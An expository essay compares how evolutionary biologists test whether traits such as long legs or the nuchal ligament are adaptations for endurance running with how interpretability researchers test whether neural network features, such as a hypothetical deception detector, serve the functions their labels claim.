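# The endurance running hypothesis and neural network interpretability: testing claims that a trait or a learned feature serves a function

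## Background: claims about what a body part or a neural feature is for

The endurance running hypothesis is that natural selection shaped much of the human body for running long distances. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how neural networks produce their outputs, usually by finding parts of a network and describing what each one does. Researchers in both fields claim that a certain part serves a certain purpose, and critics of both say that researchers name the purpose before they measure it and sometimes never measure it at all.

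### Adaptation, *Australopithecus* and *Homo*

Natural selection occurs when individuals in a population differ in a trait that their offspring tend to inherit and that affects how many of those offspring survive. Variants that leave more surviving offspring become more common over the generations. An adaptation is a trait that spread or persisted because selection favoured one of its effects.

Many traits are not adaptations. Bone is white because of the minerals that make it hard. The hardness helps an animal survive, while the whiteness is a side effect, which biologists call a by-product or spandrel. Biologists use "performance" to mean a measurable ability, such as running speed or the energy used per kilometre, through which a trait can affect survival. Anyone who calls a trait an adaptation for running is therefore claiming both that the trait improves running performance and that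 better runners left more descendants.

The hypothesis concerns a difference between two groups of hominins, *Australopithecus* and *Homo*. Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. *Australopithecus* species lived in Africa from roughly four to two million years ago and already walked upright. According to *The evolution of human fatigue resistance*, between three and four million years ago they lived in fairly open country and could stride with their hips and knees relatively straight. *Homo*, the genus that includes living people, first appears in the fossil record a little under three million years ago. *Homo erectus*, the first species with body proportions much like ours, appeared about two million years ago.

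### The hypothesis and the complaint against it

*The Energetic Paradox of Human Running and Hominid Evolution* (Carrier, 1984) starts from the observation that humans are among the best distance runners of all mammals, even though their cost of transport when running is high. The cost of transport is the energy an animal uses to move a given distance, usually per kilogram of body mass. A running human uses 0.212 millilitres of oxygen per gram of body mass for each kilometre, while a mammal of that size should use about 0.10.

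Carrier's explanation rested on how humans shed heat and how much energy they use at different speeds. Humans sweat over almost hairless skin, which probably sheds the heat of running better than panting does. A horse trots most efficiently at one speed and gallops most efficiently at another, whereas a human runner uses about the same energy per kilometre at any speed from 8 to 20 kilometres an hour. An early hunter could therefore have picked the pace that was least efficient for the prey, kept it up through the midday heat, and waited for the animal to tire. Carrier called this analysis "incomplete and largely speculative" and listed predictions that could prove wrong, including that human endurance should improve relative to that of prey as the air gets hotter. In a comment printed with the article, Tasuku Kimura, a primate researcher at Kyoto University, called the idea very attractive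 but added that Carrier "does not demonstrate it".

Bramble and Lieberman published the best-known version twenty years later, in *Endurance running and the evolution of Homo* (2004). They defined endurance running as running many kilometres over a long time using aerobic metabolism, which distinguishes it from sprinting, which humans do poorly. They argued that the capacity for endurance running arose in *Homo* about two million years ago and may have done much to shape the human body.

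The argument starts from mechanical differences between walking and running. A walker vaults over a nearly straight leg, like an upside-down pendulum, while a runner lands on a bent leg whose tendons stretch, store energy and return some of it at push-off. Running also shakes the trunk and head more. Bramble and Lieberman reasoned that springs in the leg and foot, and structures that steady the upper body, would help a walker little, so selection for walking could not explain all of them. They tabulated more than two dozen skeletal traits and gave nearly every one a role in running. They took seriously the rival view that human running is a by-product of better walking, and conceded that most of the features involved had not been "explicitly evaluated in the human fossil record".

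Another criticism is that most of the traits on the list had not been tested for their effect on walking or running. Accounts of the debate sometimes credit this criticism to the anthropologist Herman Pontzer, but his objection in the summary of *Ecological energetics in early Homo* (Pontzer, 2012) is about timing. Many of the features below the skull that supposedly arose in *Homo*, including longer hind limbs, were already present in *Australopithecus*. He takes this as a challenge to the idea that walking and running performance changed much in early *Homo*.

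Either of the two objections could be right without the other. For example, long legs might be older than *Homo* and still reduce the energy needed for running, and a trait that is new in *Homo* might not help with running at all.

### Networks, features and labels

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture or text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule (for instance, replacing negative numbers with zero) and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers computed inside the network for a given input are called its internal activity, and each position in a list is called a unit, or neuron.

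Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts from more or less random weights and a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For each weight *w*, the training program works out how the loss *L* would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent, and training repeats it over a vast number of examples. Developers usually save copies of the network, called checkpoints, along the way. Training produces a working network but doesn't explain how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) says that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result.

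The curve detector is one of the better-studied units in image-recognition networks. It becomes active when the picture contains a curved line. The unit is a feature, meaning a direction or unit in the network's internal activity that researchers treat as representing something. "Curve detector" is its label, a short description of what it represents or does. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers also use "feature" for the curve in the picture. Using one word for both obscures the question of whether the internal part actually represents the external thing.

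The simplest way to label a feature is to collect the inputs on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. A person or a language model can do this. Sharkey and colleagues note that the result is only a correlation. They distinguish describing what makes a part active from describing what happens in the network afterwards, and would prefer to have both. Researchers later replaced the curve detector's parts with simple handmade versions, which was a much harder test of whether they had understood it.

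Single units are seldom so tidy. Many respond to several unrelated things, and a popular explanation is that networks pack in more features than they have units by spreading each feature across many units, as a direction in the space of possible activity. To recover those directions, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activity **x** as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

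**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**d**ₙ

Each **d** is a fixed direction, each *f* measures how active that direction is on the current input, and **b** is a constant. Training pushes the sum towards **x** while keeping most of the *f*s at zero. If a network spread its response to curves over fifty units, a good autoencoder would represent that response with one **d**, whose *f* rose on pictures with curves and stayed at zero on the rest. Someone would still have to look at those pictures and label the direction "curves".

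The rewriting loses a good deal of information. When researchers replaced internal activity in GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, the loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Even perfect labels for those features would therefore have left part of the network's behaviour unexplained. The labels are also often far from perfect. Sharkey and colleagues say that interpretability researchers have commonly mistaken their hypotheses about a part for conclusions, and critics say much the same about the list of running traits.

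### Four things a function claim can mean

A researcher studying endurance running might write "this ligament steadies the head in running", and an interpretability researcher might write "this feature detects deception". The ligament is the nuchal ligament, a band that runs from the back of the skull down the neck. The feature is hypothetical, but Williams and colleagues list detecting deceptive behaviour from a model's internals among the open problems in interpretability. Each sentence could be read in at least four ways.

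| Reading | "This ligament steadies the head in running" | "This feature detects deception" |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Animals that run have the ligament. | The feature is active when the text involves deception. |
| Effect | A runner's head would pitch more without it. | The network would handle deception differently without it. |
| Specific effect | It does more for the head in running than in other activities. | Removing it changes how the network handles deception more than how it handles anything else. |
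| Origin | It spread because it steadied the heads of ancestors who ran. | Training produced it because a response to deception lowered the loss. |

A trait's presence is the easiest of these to establish. Bramble and Lieberman observe that dogs, horses and hares have a nuchal ligament, that chimpanzees lack one, and that australopithecines apparently lacked one too, since their skulls do not show the line it leaves on the bone. This pattern suggests that the ligament helps with running. But elephants also have one, because their heads are massive, so the pattern also fits a ligament that holds up a heavy skull.

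A feature that is active on deceptive text has even more possible interpretations. It might respond to the word "lie", to crime fiction, to a suspicious tone, or to occasions when the model itself is misleading someone. Only the last would be much use to someone monitoring the model. Williams and colleagues also ask whether current models have the mental states that lying requires.

Showing that something has an effect requires changing it, which is fairly easy inside a neural network. Researchers can remove or neutralise a part and measure what changes (ablation), or add a feature's direction to the internal activity and watch the behaviour (steering). They can also copy activity from one input into the processing of another (activation patching). In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model completes "the capital of France is" while researchers insert activity from "the capital of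 Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the inserted activity helps determine which capital the model names. The test cannot identify which parts carry the information that the answer should be a city, because that information is the same in both prompts.

Anatomists can't cut a healthy runner's neck ligament to see what it does, so they test its function indirectly. In *Neuromechanical linkage between the head and forearm during running*, researchers added weight to people's faces or hands and recorded muscle activity as they ran. Weight in either place raised the activity of both the biceps and the upper part of the trapezius, the muscle between shoulder and head. The researchers concluded that the arm and head work as a linked system that keeps the gaze stable. This is evidence about the muscles around the ligament, but it doesn't show how much the ligament itself contributes.

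The same experiment bears on specific effect, because the participants also walked, and the linkage did not appear when they did. That result favours running over walking, but it cannot favour endurance running over sprinting. Testing the hypothesis requires that comparison too, because a steady head is presumably useful to anyone moving fast. Testing a deception feature requires the same kind of comparison. If an ablation damages the model's grammar, its lies will change along with everything else it writes, so the change in the lies will provide very little evidence about deception.

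Even a strong and specific effect would not show why a part or feature first arose. Bramble and Lieberman themselves say that longer legs help with both walking and running. If selection favoured longer legs for walking, their benefit to runners is a by-product, however large it is. Similarly, a feature could have formed because it helped a model predict the dialogue in novels, and only later turned out to respond when a user lies. Nor does a part's origin show what it does now, because a part can persist after it loses the usefulness that explains it. Philosophers therefore distinguish a part's causal-role function, which is what it contributes now, from its selected-effect function, which is the past effect that explains why it exists.

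Claims about origin need evidence about the past, which is much easier to get for neural networks than for human bodies. The fossil record that Bramble and Lieberman reviewed contains no foot bones of early *Homo erectus*, and it may never be possible to work out the length of an Achilles tendon from bone. A neural network's past is its training run, which anyone who kept the checkpoints can examine.

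## The just-so objection to adaptive explanations and the replies to it

Biologists call an account of what a trait evolved for a just-so story when they find it doubtful because it fits the known facts but nobody has put it to a test it could fail. The phrase comes from Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories*, children's tales with titles such as "How the camel got his hump". *Bergmann’s rule is a “just-so” story of human body size* quotes Kipling's explanation of the title, which is that he told the tales to his daughter at bedtime and she would not let him change a word.

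The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin made the classic version of the objection in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). They attacked what they called the adaptationist programme, the habit of treating natural selection as the cause of nearly every feature of an organism.

### Gould and Lewontin's argument

Gould and Lewontin begin with the dome of St Mark's in Venice, which rests on rounded arches. Wherever two of the arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. Each of the four spandrels holds a mosaic that fits it beautifully, with an evangelist in the broad upper part and, below him, a man representing a biblical river who pours water into the narrowing point. Any dome built on rounded arches leaves these spaces, and the mosaicists made use of them. A visitor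 who supposed that the architect made the triangles to hold the pictures would be making the same mistake as Dr Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide*, who says that noses exist to carry spectacles.

Gould and Lewontin argue that biologists reach the same mistake in stages. Biologists start by dividing the organism into traits, as if each were a real unit with its own history. Gould and Lewontin's counterexample is the chin, which people try to explain because it looks like a distinct part. The lower jaw has two growth zones, one around the teeth and one in the bone beneath. A chin can appear simply because the upper zone shrinks more than the lower, so selection may have acted on teeth and jaws without acting on chins.

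Next, the biologist proposes a purpose for each trait and assumes that selection has made the trait nearly ideal for it. If a trait plainly falls short, the biologist calls it a compromise and says that improving it would have harmed another. Real compromises exist, but the biologist can give this explanation whatever the facts are. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* describes a case from brain research. One theory held that brain activity always balances exactly between order and disorder, where it would carry information best. After evidence showed that it does not, the theory became that the brain makes the best trade-off between that balance and the competing benefits of flexibility or stability.

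Gould and Lewontin object that when one adaptive explanation fails, biologists look for another instead of asking whether the trait has a purpose at all. Biologists once thought that the zigzag edges of some shells strengthened them, and later that the edges worked as a sieve. They explained the Inuit face as an adaptation to cold, and then as an adaptation to heavy chewing. Gould and Lewontin allow that the newer explanations may all be right.

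Finally, the biologist accepts a purpose because it fits the facts. Gould and Lewontin's example is a 1976 experiment in which David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the male was away. He did this once before the female laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning male was aggressive towards both the dummy and his mate. His aggression towards the dummy then declined, and his aggression towards his mate almost disappeared. Barash concluded that males respond to rivals most strongly while a rival could still father the chicks. But the males might have recognised the dummy from the earlier trials. Barash could have separated the two explanations by showing the dummy for the first time to a male whose mate had already laid, but he did not.

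Another team repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds and found that males never attacked their mates. They suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in this species, and wrote that both results fit evolutionary theory, "as we presume any careful study would." Gould and Lewontin asked what use a theory is if no careful study can count against it.

### Other ways a useful trait can arise

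Gould and Lewontin list several alternatives to selection for a purpose. One is drift, the spread or loss of variants by chance in a finite population. If a new mutation gives its carriers a reproductive advantage *s*, its probability of becoming established is only about 2*s*, so a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage disappears about 98 times in 100. A mutation that made early humans slightly better runners would therefore probably have disappeared. Drift can also spread a harmful variant through a whole population, and often does so when the population size multiplied by the strength of selection is about one or less. In a population of 1,000, that covers disadvantages of up to about a tenth of one per cent.

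A body part can also change because another part does. Breeding experiments on mice showed that selection for body size alone also changes the brain, whose mass rises roughly as body mass to the power 0.35. At that rate, doubling body mass would enlarge the brain by about 27 per cent without any selection for larger brains. Selection for taller bodies, for whatever reason, could lengthen legs in the same way.

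How an animal grows also limits the variation that selection can act on. Many molluscs produce the same slanting or chevron-like pattern, either as ridges or as colour. In some clams the colours are invisible, because the animal lives under sediment or has an opaque outer layer over its shell. In one unusual clam, triangles in this pattern let light through to algae living inside it. A biologist who knew only that clam would probably conclude that the pattern evolved to let in light.

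A good fit between an organism and its environment can even develop within a lifetime. Genetically identical members of a coral colony grow into different shapes that suit the currents around them. A runner's body also changes with training, so a difference between trained and untrained people is no evidence of selection for running.

The alternative that matters most for running is later reuse. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, reserved "adaptation" for a trait that selection built for its present role. They called a trait an exaptation if it is useful now but arose for another use or for none. Their first example, taken from Darwin, is the gaps between the unfused skull bones of young mammals, which help the animal through the birth canal. Young birds and reptiles hatch from eggs and have the gaps too, so the gaps evolved before the kind of birth they now make easier.

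Exaptation and adaptation can alternate in the history of one part. Gould and Vrba illustrate this with a scenario in which feathers first kept an animal warm, larger feathers on the arms then helped it catch insects, and selection later modified the whole arrangement for flight. They noted that a feathered running dinosaur ancestral to birds would show that the first feathers were not for flying. Fossil hunters in China have since found feathered dinosaurs that could not fly. If long legs evolved for walking, they are likewise an exaptation for running, and selection for running could still have altered them afterwards. In that case, the endurance running hypothesis could be right about some later change to the legs even if it is wrong about why they grew long.

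Gould and Vrba also describe how a trait's present use misled an expert. Female spotted hyenas have genitals that look almost exactly like a male's, and hyenas inspect each other's genitals when they meet. Hans Kruuk, the leading authority on the species, wrote that it was impossible to think of any purpose for the female's organs other than this greeting. Gould and Vrba suggested that selection had favoured large, dominant females with high levels of male hormones, and that the genitals were a side effect. A 1979 study had found similar levels of these hormones in male and female spotted hyenas, but much lower levels in females than in males in two related species without the unusual genitals. By-product explanations also need tests, because this was a correlation, and Gould and Vrba acknowledged that the greeting could have come first and the hormones followed.

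### Replies to the objection

In *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983), Ernst Mayr, a leading evolutionary biologist, called the attack on unsupported adaptive explanations "fully justified". But he saw nothing wrong with trying a second adaptive hypothesis when the first one fails. Researchers studying how birds navigate investigated the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn, and Mayr asked why students of evolution should not do the same.

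He also argued that asking what a part is for leads to discoveries. William Harvey asked why veins have valves, which helped him discover the circulation of the blood. This is a good argument for asking the question in physiology, but Harvey wanted to know what the valves do now and did not have to find out how they evolved.

Mayr's fleas are a better example. Unrelated fleas that live on the same kind of host have often evolved similar bristles, which match the host's hair so closely that a specialist can correctly describe some features of the host from a new species of flea. Each new flea species is another test that the adaptive explanation could fail. Human running allows far fewer such tests, because only one living primate runs long distances on two legs.

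The weakest part of Mayr's reply is his reason for considering selection before chance. He wrote that nobody can prove a trait arose by chance, but that one can make selection probable by showing that it would favour the trait. But this argument gives evidence that the trait is useful, and Gould and Vrba had argued that usefulness does not establish origin. Chance also turned out to be easier to study than Mayr expected. In the same year, the geneticist Martin Kreitman introduced a statistical way to distinguish selection from drift using DNA sequences.

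Some of the dispute arises because "adaptationism" can mean three different things, which *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2001) distinguishes. Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is so powerful that it accounts for most of what evolves. Explanatory adaptationism is the view that the apparent design of organisms is biology's central problem and that selection solves it, even if most traits have other causes. Methodological adaptationism is advice to look for adaptations first, whatever the search finds. Evidence against one need not count against the others. The clams with hidden colours are a problem for the empirical claim, for example, but Mayr was mostly defending the method. The endurance running hypothesis does not depend on any of the three, since it concerns a single lineage and could be true even if most traits elsewhere were by-products.

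Lloyd (2015), in *Adaptationism and the Logic of Research Questions*, thinks the method does harm too, because it starts by asking "What is the function of this trait?", which allows only answers that name a function. Asking "Does this trait have a function?" also allows the answer that the trait is a side effect or was inherited from an ancestor. For example, a biologist who asks what men's nipples are for has to invent a function, while one who asks whether they have a function can reply that women's nipples feed infants and that men have them because both sexes share the early development that produces them.

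Lloyd adds that the possible causes can work together, so each explanation needs its own evidence, and refuting an adaptive one does not show that the trait is a by-product. She has no rule for when to stop looking, but stopping at the first good explanation can miss other causes. For example, ordinary tree frogs and glass frogs are both green, and camouflage seems to explain both. But glass frogs produce the colour differently, and researchers who wondered why discovered that glass frogs also match leaves in infrared light. Glass frogs live in the same regions as pit vipers, which hunt by sensing infrared.

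Bausman (2022) replied in *The Role of Starting Points to Order Investigation*, defending starting with selection provided that researchers go on to consider other causes. He compared them with ecologists who study which species live together. Some ecologists start from competition between species and others from chance, and both add further causes when their first models fit badly. This seems right, but Lloyd's complaint is that many adaptationists never go on to consider other causes.

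Asking a better question helps little if the evidence no longer exists. *Explanations for adaptations, just‐so stories, and limitations on evidence in evolutionary biology* (Smith, 2016) lists ten difficulties in explaining why a trait arose, with upright walking as one example. Researchers have to judge how a change in a bone affected reproduction without seeing the animal move or counting its offspring. They have only some of its hard parts and none of its soft tissue, and the geological record is too coarse to show many events that may have mattered.

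Smith and Wood (2017) argue in *The principles and practice of human evolution research* that science cannot settle why a unique past event happened, and that students of human evolution should stop asking many of their usual questions. But they also describe uniqueness as "a decision about how to categorize". Human running is unique as a combination of traits, but horses also sweat and dogs also have a nuchal ligament. Researchers who are willing to divide the body into traits can therefore compare humans with other animals one trait at a time.

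### Untestable, untested and refuted claims

People use "just-so story" for at least three different faults, including being untestable and being untested. A claim such as "this trait must have been useful for something" is untestable because no observation could count against it. Barash's account of his bluebirds was only untested, since he could have tested it with one more visit to a nest with a dummy bird. The difference also matters in psychology, where *Why isn't everyone an evolutionary psychologist?* argues that critics treat evolutionary hypotheses as impossible to test when they are only difficult to test.

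Other claims have been tested and failed. Gould and Lewontin repeat a story in which the philosopher Herbert Spencer told the scientist Francis Galton that fingerprint ridges protect the delicate openings of the sweat glands in the furrows between them. Galton replied that the glands open along the crests of the ridges. Spencer was wrong, but his claim was easier to test than many that sound better, because anyone could refute it by looking closely at a finger.

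Critics of the endurance running hypothesis have mainly objected that it is untested, and Bramble and Lieberman conceded this for most of the features on their list. Pontzer's objection that *Australopithecus* already had long legs is closer to a claim that the hypothesis has failed, at least for that trait. It is harder to argue that the hypothesis is untestable, because Carrier listed predictions that could turn out false, and researchers can measure in a laboratory whether a trait helps a living runner. Smith and Wood's argument applies most strongly to the claim that better runners left more descendants two million years ago.

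People can also make an untested claim untestable by the way they defend it. If one trait on Bramble and Lieberman's list turns out not to help runners, a defender can drop it and keep the rest. Unless someone decides in advance how many such failures would refute the hypothesis, no single measurement will be strong evidence against it.

### Choosing the units

Counting traits makes sense only if the traits are separate. If one change in growth enlarged several joints at once, listing each joint would count that change several times. Mayr and his opponents largely agreed on this. He conceded that it would be absurd to divide an organism into ever smaller traits and seek a purpose for each, and he described the chin as a compromise between two growth zones, each under selection. This explanation keeps a role for selection, but applies it to the growth zones instead of the chin.

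The same problem arises with the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. A common way to train the autoencoder is to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ*(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + … + |*f*ₙ|)

The first term measures how far the rewritten activity **x̂** is from the original **x**. The second penalizes each entry in use in proportion to its activity *f*, with *λ* setting the strength of the penalty. Neither term measures how the original network uses its activity.

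Suppose that a network represents red along one direction and circles along another at right angles to it, and that each dictionary entry has a length of one. A picture of a red circle produces one unit of activity along each direction. An autoencoder with separate entries for red and circle reproduces this activity with a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry pointing midway between them reproduces it with an activation of *f* = √2, or about 1.41. Training penalises total activation, so if red circles are common enough, it can produce a "red circle" entry even though the network handles colour and shape separately. Someone who looked at the pictures that activate this entry would label it "red circle", which describes the entry correctly but gives a false idea of how the network works.

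Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, *n*, and the sparsity penalty, *λ*. They then train the autoencoder, which determines the directions, and afterwards ask what function each direction serves. As a precaution, they can train several autoencoders with different settings. If an entry appears at only one setting, its label may describe that dictionary better than it describes the network.

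## What "function" means for an organ and for a trained network

After picking out a part, researchers have to decide which of its effects is its function. The standard example in philosophy is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Almost everyone agrees that pumping is its function, but philosophers give two different reasons, and each requires different evidence.

### Causal-role functions

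Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, held that scientists talk about functions to explain what a larger system can do. An assembly line can build a car because each worker can do a simple job and they do these jobs in the right order. Workers can also whistle, but whistling doesn't help explain how the line builds cars. Similarly, the circulatory system can carry oxygen around the body partly because the heart can pump.

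When we explain how a system can do G, a part of the system has the function of doing F, relative to that explanation, if it can do F in the system and this ability is part of the correct explanation of G. This is called causal-role function, and it depends on what we are trying to explain. For example, the heart's noise helps explain how a doctor detects disease with a stethoscope.

This account looks too generous. Every part of the circulatory system makes some sound, and the heart gives the combined sound its throb, so throbbing would seem to count as a function of the heart relative to the system's ability to make noise. Cummins replied that such an explanation is hardly worth giving, because the parts' abilities are about as complicated as the whole's and of the same kind. Talk of functions is most useful when simple parts produce a sophisticated ability through their organisation, though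 he accepted that this is a matter of degree. Neural networks fit this description well, since they produce fluent text from multiplication and addition.

Causal-role functions don't depend on survival. Cummins argued that if flying stopped helping pigeons survive, their wings would still have the function of enabling them to fly. Likewise, long legs could have a function in running even if running never helped any ancestor leave more children.

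Researchers look for a part's causal role by interfering with the part and observing the effect on the system. But stopping a heart ends both the pumping and the noise, so it can't show which of them the circulation needs. An artificial pump that kept the blood moving without the thump would show that the circulation doesn't need the noise. Removing a part can also hide its function. A person who loses one kidney still clears waste from the blood because the other kidney continues to do so, even though clearing waste was a function of both.

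### Selected-effect functions

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a part's function helps explain why the part is there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this idea into the selected-effects theory, under which a part's function is the effect that led selection to favour it in the past. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise, because pumping well helped ancestors leave more descendants and the noise did not.

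*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2016) gives three reasons to accept the theory. First, it separates functions from lucky accidents. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only breathing explains why people have noses. Second, it makes sense of what biologists mean when they say zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Third, it allows for malfunction. A broken arm keeps its function even when it can't perform it, because the function depends on the arm's history, not its present abilities.

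Cummins had denied that selection can explain a part's presence in this way. He argued that a mutation produces a new structure regardless of what the structure does, and selection only removes some of the results. His example was the contractile vacuole, a small sac that single-celled organisms in fresh water use to expel excess water. Some marine species also have the sac, although they have no excess water to expel, and he thought its presence almost certainly had the same explanation in both groups.

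This is a fair point about how an individual comes to have a trait, but selected-effects theorists can make a claim about populations instead. Garson says that stripes are still found among zebras partly because they deterred flies. The endurance running hypothesis likewise concerns why certain traits spread in the *Homo* population, not how the first child with longer legs came to have them.

Evidence for a selected effect has to show that the trait affected reproduction and which of its effects was responsible. This is easy for the heart, because a vertebrate soon dies without circulation, while a heart that pumped blood silently would do no obvious harm. It is harder for long legs, because they could have helped with both walking and running.

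### Dividing selection among several abilities

The biologist Stevan Arnold (1983), in *Morphology, Performance and Fitness*, showed how to divide the problem into measurable parts. One part is how much a trait changes a performance, which researchers can often measure in a laboratory. The other is how much that performance changes fitness, meaning the number of surviving offspring, which they have to measure in the wild. For a trait that affects several performances, the parts combine like this:

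*β* = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*q*ₖ

Here *β* is the strength of selection on the trait, defined as the change in relative fitness expected if the trait increased by one unit and the other measured traits stayed the same. Each *p* is the change in one performance per unit of the trait. Each *q* is the change in relative fitness per unit of that performance, with the other performances held constant.

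Suppose that longer legs reduce oxygen use in both walking and running in some early human population. The numbers below are invented and are in millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body mass per kilometre.

| Activity | Change in cost per extra centimetre of leg (*p*) | Change in fitness per extra millilitre of cost (*q*) | Selection through this activity (*p* × *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | −0.5 | −0.8% | +0.4% |
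| Running | −1.0 | −0.1% | +0.1% |
| Both | | | +0.5% |

An extra centimetre of leg saves a runner twice as much energy per kilometre as it saves a walker. But these people walk all day and seldom run, so four-fifths of the selection for longer legs comes from walking. A physiologist who tested them on a treadmill would correctly find that long legs reduce the energy used in running, but would be wrong to conclude that long legs evolved for running.

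Now suppose that the same people live by chasing game, so that an extra millilitre of oxygen used in running also lowers fitness by 0.8 per cent. Walking still contributes 0.4 per cent, so two-thirds of the selection comes from running. The treadmill results are the same in both cases because only the people's way of life has changed. Later versions of Arnold's scheme allow for such changes in behaviour. Orr and Garland (2017), in *Complex Reproductive Traits and Whole-Organism Performance*, describe behaviour as a filter between what an animal can do and its fitness.

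If longer legs also broke more often, and the injuries reduced fitness by 0.5 per cent per centimetre, they would cancel the benefit and *β* would be zero. Selection would then not lengthen the legs, although long legs would still help both walkers and runners.

The values of *q* are also easy to get wrong. Suppose that people in the table differ in the energy they use to walk and run only because their legs differ in length. A researcher who recorded only fitness and energy use in running would find that fitness fell by 0.5 per cent for each extra millilitre, five times the true effect, because inefficient runners would also be inefficient walkers. Recording energy use in walking as well wouldn't help, since the two measurements would rise and fall together. The researcher would need some people who walk efficiently but run inefficiently, or the reverse. Arnold called unmeasured traits a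 major limitation of his method and thought researchers could reduce the problem but never remove it.

His own example was the jaws of snakes. Arnold warned that the lower jaw is not necessarily more important for swallowing large prey than the supratemporal, a small bone at the back of the skull, just because it is longer. A bone's importance depends on how much swallowing ability changes as that bone varies. The only way to find out is to give prey of different sizes to many snakes whose bones differ.

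In 1983 he knew of no study that had measured both parts of the formula. He and Albert Bennett had tested how newborn garter snakes from 15 litters moved, then marked the snakes and released them, hoping to recapture the survivors. Nobody can do this with early *Homo*, so evidence about *q* for human running will always be indirect.

### Whether training is a kind of selection

Cummins allowed that a function can explain why something is there if somebody put it there for that purpose, as a maker puts the pointer on a sundial. He also imagined a stone that fell from a ruined building and stuck in a mosaic, where local people have told the time by its shadow ever since. The stone now functions as a pointer, but that doesn't explain how it got there. People build neural networks, but no engineer put a curve detector into an image-recognition network, so if the detector's function explains its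 presence, the explanation has to come from training.

There is a good case that parts of a trained network can have functions in the same sense that organs do. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so a weight's effect on the loss helps to explain its later value, much as the effect that stripes have on flies helps to explain why zebras are striped.

The traditional selected-effects theory requires reproduction, but Garson argues that this requirement is arbitrary. In the growing brain, some connections between neurons last longer than others because of what they do. These connections don't reproduce, but Garson thinks that outlasting the alternatives in this way is enough to give them functions. He says the same of trial-and-error learning, as when an infant finds that a piercing cry brings its father and starts crying that way more often. He argues that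 the three reasons for accepting the traditional theory equally support a broader theory that doesn't require reproduction.

Training can also explain why a network has its form. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, compare training to evolution under a demanding task. They cite networks trained only to recognise objects. Activity inside these networks predicted the responses of neurons in primates' visual systems at least as well as models fitted directly to those responses. They infer that the task has few good solutions, so brains and networks arrive at similar ones. They add that if a task has many very different solutions, the one that appears is mostly an accident of history. In that case, a feature can be useful even though the task did not require it.

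The case against starts from a general problem for Garson's theory. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but nobody thinks that resisting the waves is the function of their hardness. To exclude such cases, Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, requires a population, which he defines as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. He reports that several critics have attacked this part of the theory.

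Such a population is hard to find in an ordinary training run. There is usually one network, it has no offspring, and training changes its weights without removing any. Features do compete in a sense, because once one unit responds well to curves, less error remains to push other units towards curves. But a feature's weights change at every step, so if we treat features as the individuals, it is unclear what it would mean for the same feature to survive. Models form a more convincing population, because less successful ones soon go out of use. That process selects whole models, though, so we can learn little from it about any one feature inside them.

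On Millikan's theory, a new trait with no selection history of its own can derive a function from whatever produced it. A chameleon may turn a colour that no chameleon has been before, and the colour is still for camouflage because the mechanism that produced it is. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* takes up the objection that the theory cannot give such new traits functions. A feature might similarly derive a function from the training program, which engineers keep copying because it lowers the loss. But this would give every feature the same function, lowering the loss, and would not show whether a particular feature does so by detecting deception.

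The case for selected-effect functions in the model is even weaker for the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, because the model's own training did not produce those entries. An entry labelled "deception" exists as a unit because it helped the autoencoder reconstruct the model's activity. The model may still have developed activity along the entry's direction because doing so helped it predict deceptive text, but that claim needs its own evidence.

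Whether training counts as "selection" depends partly on how the word is defined. A researcher can avoid the word and ask whether a feature would have formed if it had not lowered the loss, and which predictions it improved. Even if training closely resembled evolution, these questions would be no more likely to have tidy answers. In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) describe evolution and network training as blind fitting processes, and think that people mistake the results in brains and artificial networks for elegant design.

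### The chain rule and Arnold's formula

The mathematics of training does resemble Arnold's formula. Suppose that a weight *w* affects the loss *L* only through a set of quantities further along in the network, *h*₁ to *h*ₖ. The chain rule of calculus then gives the weight's total effect:

∂*L*/∂*w* = (∂*h*₁/∂*w*)(∂*L*/∂*h*₁) + … + (∂*h*ₖ/∂*w*)(∂*L*/∂*h*ₖ)

Each product is the weight's effect on one quantity times that quantity's effect on the loss, just as Arnold multiplies a trait's effect on a performance by that performance's effect on fitness.

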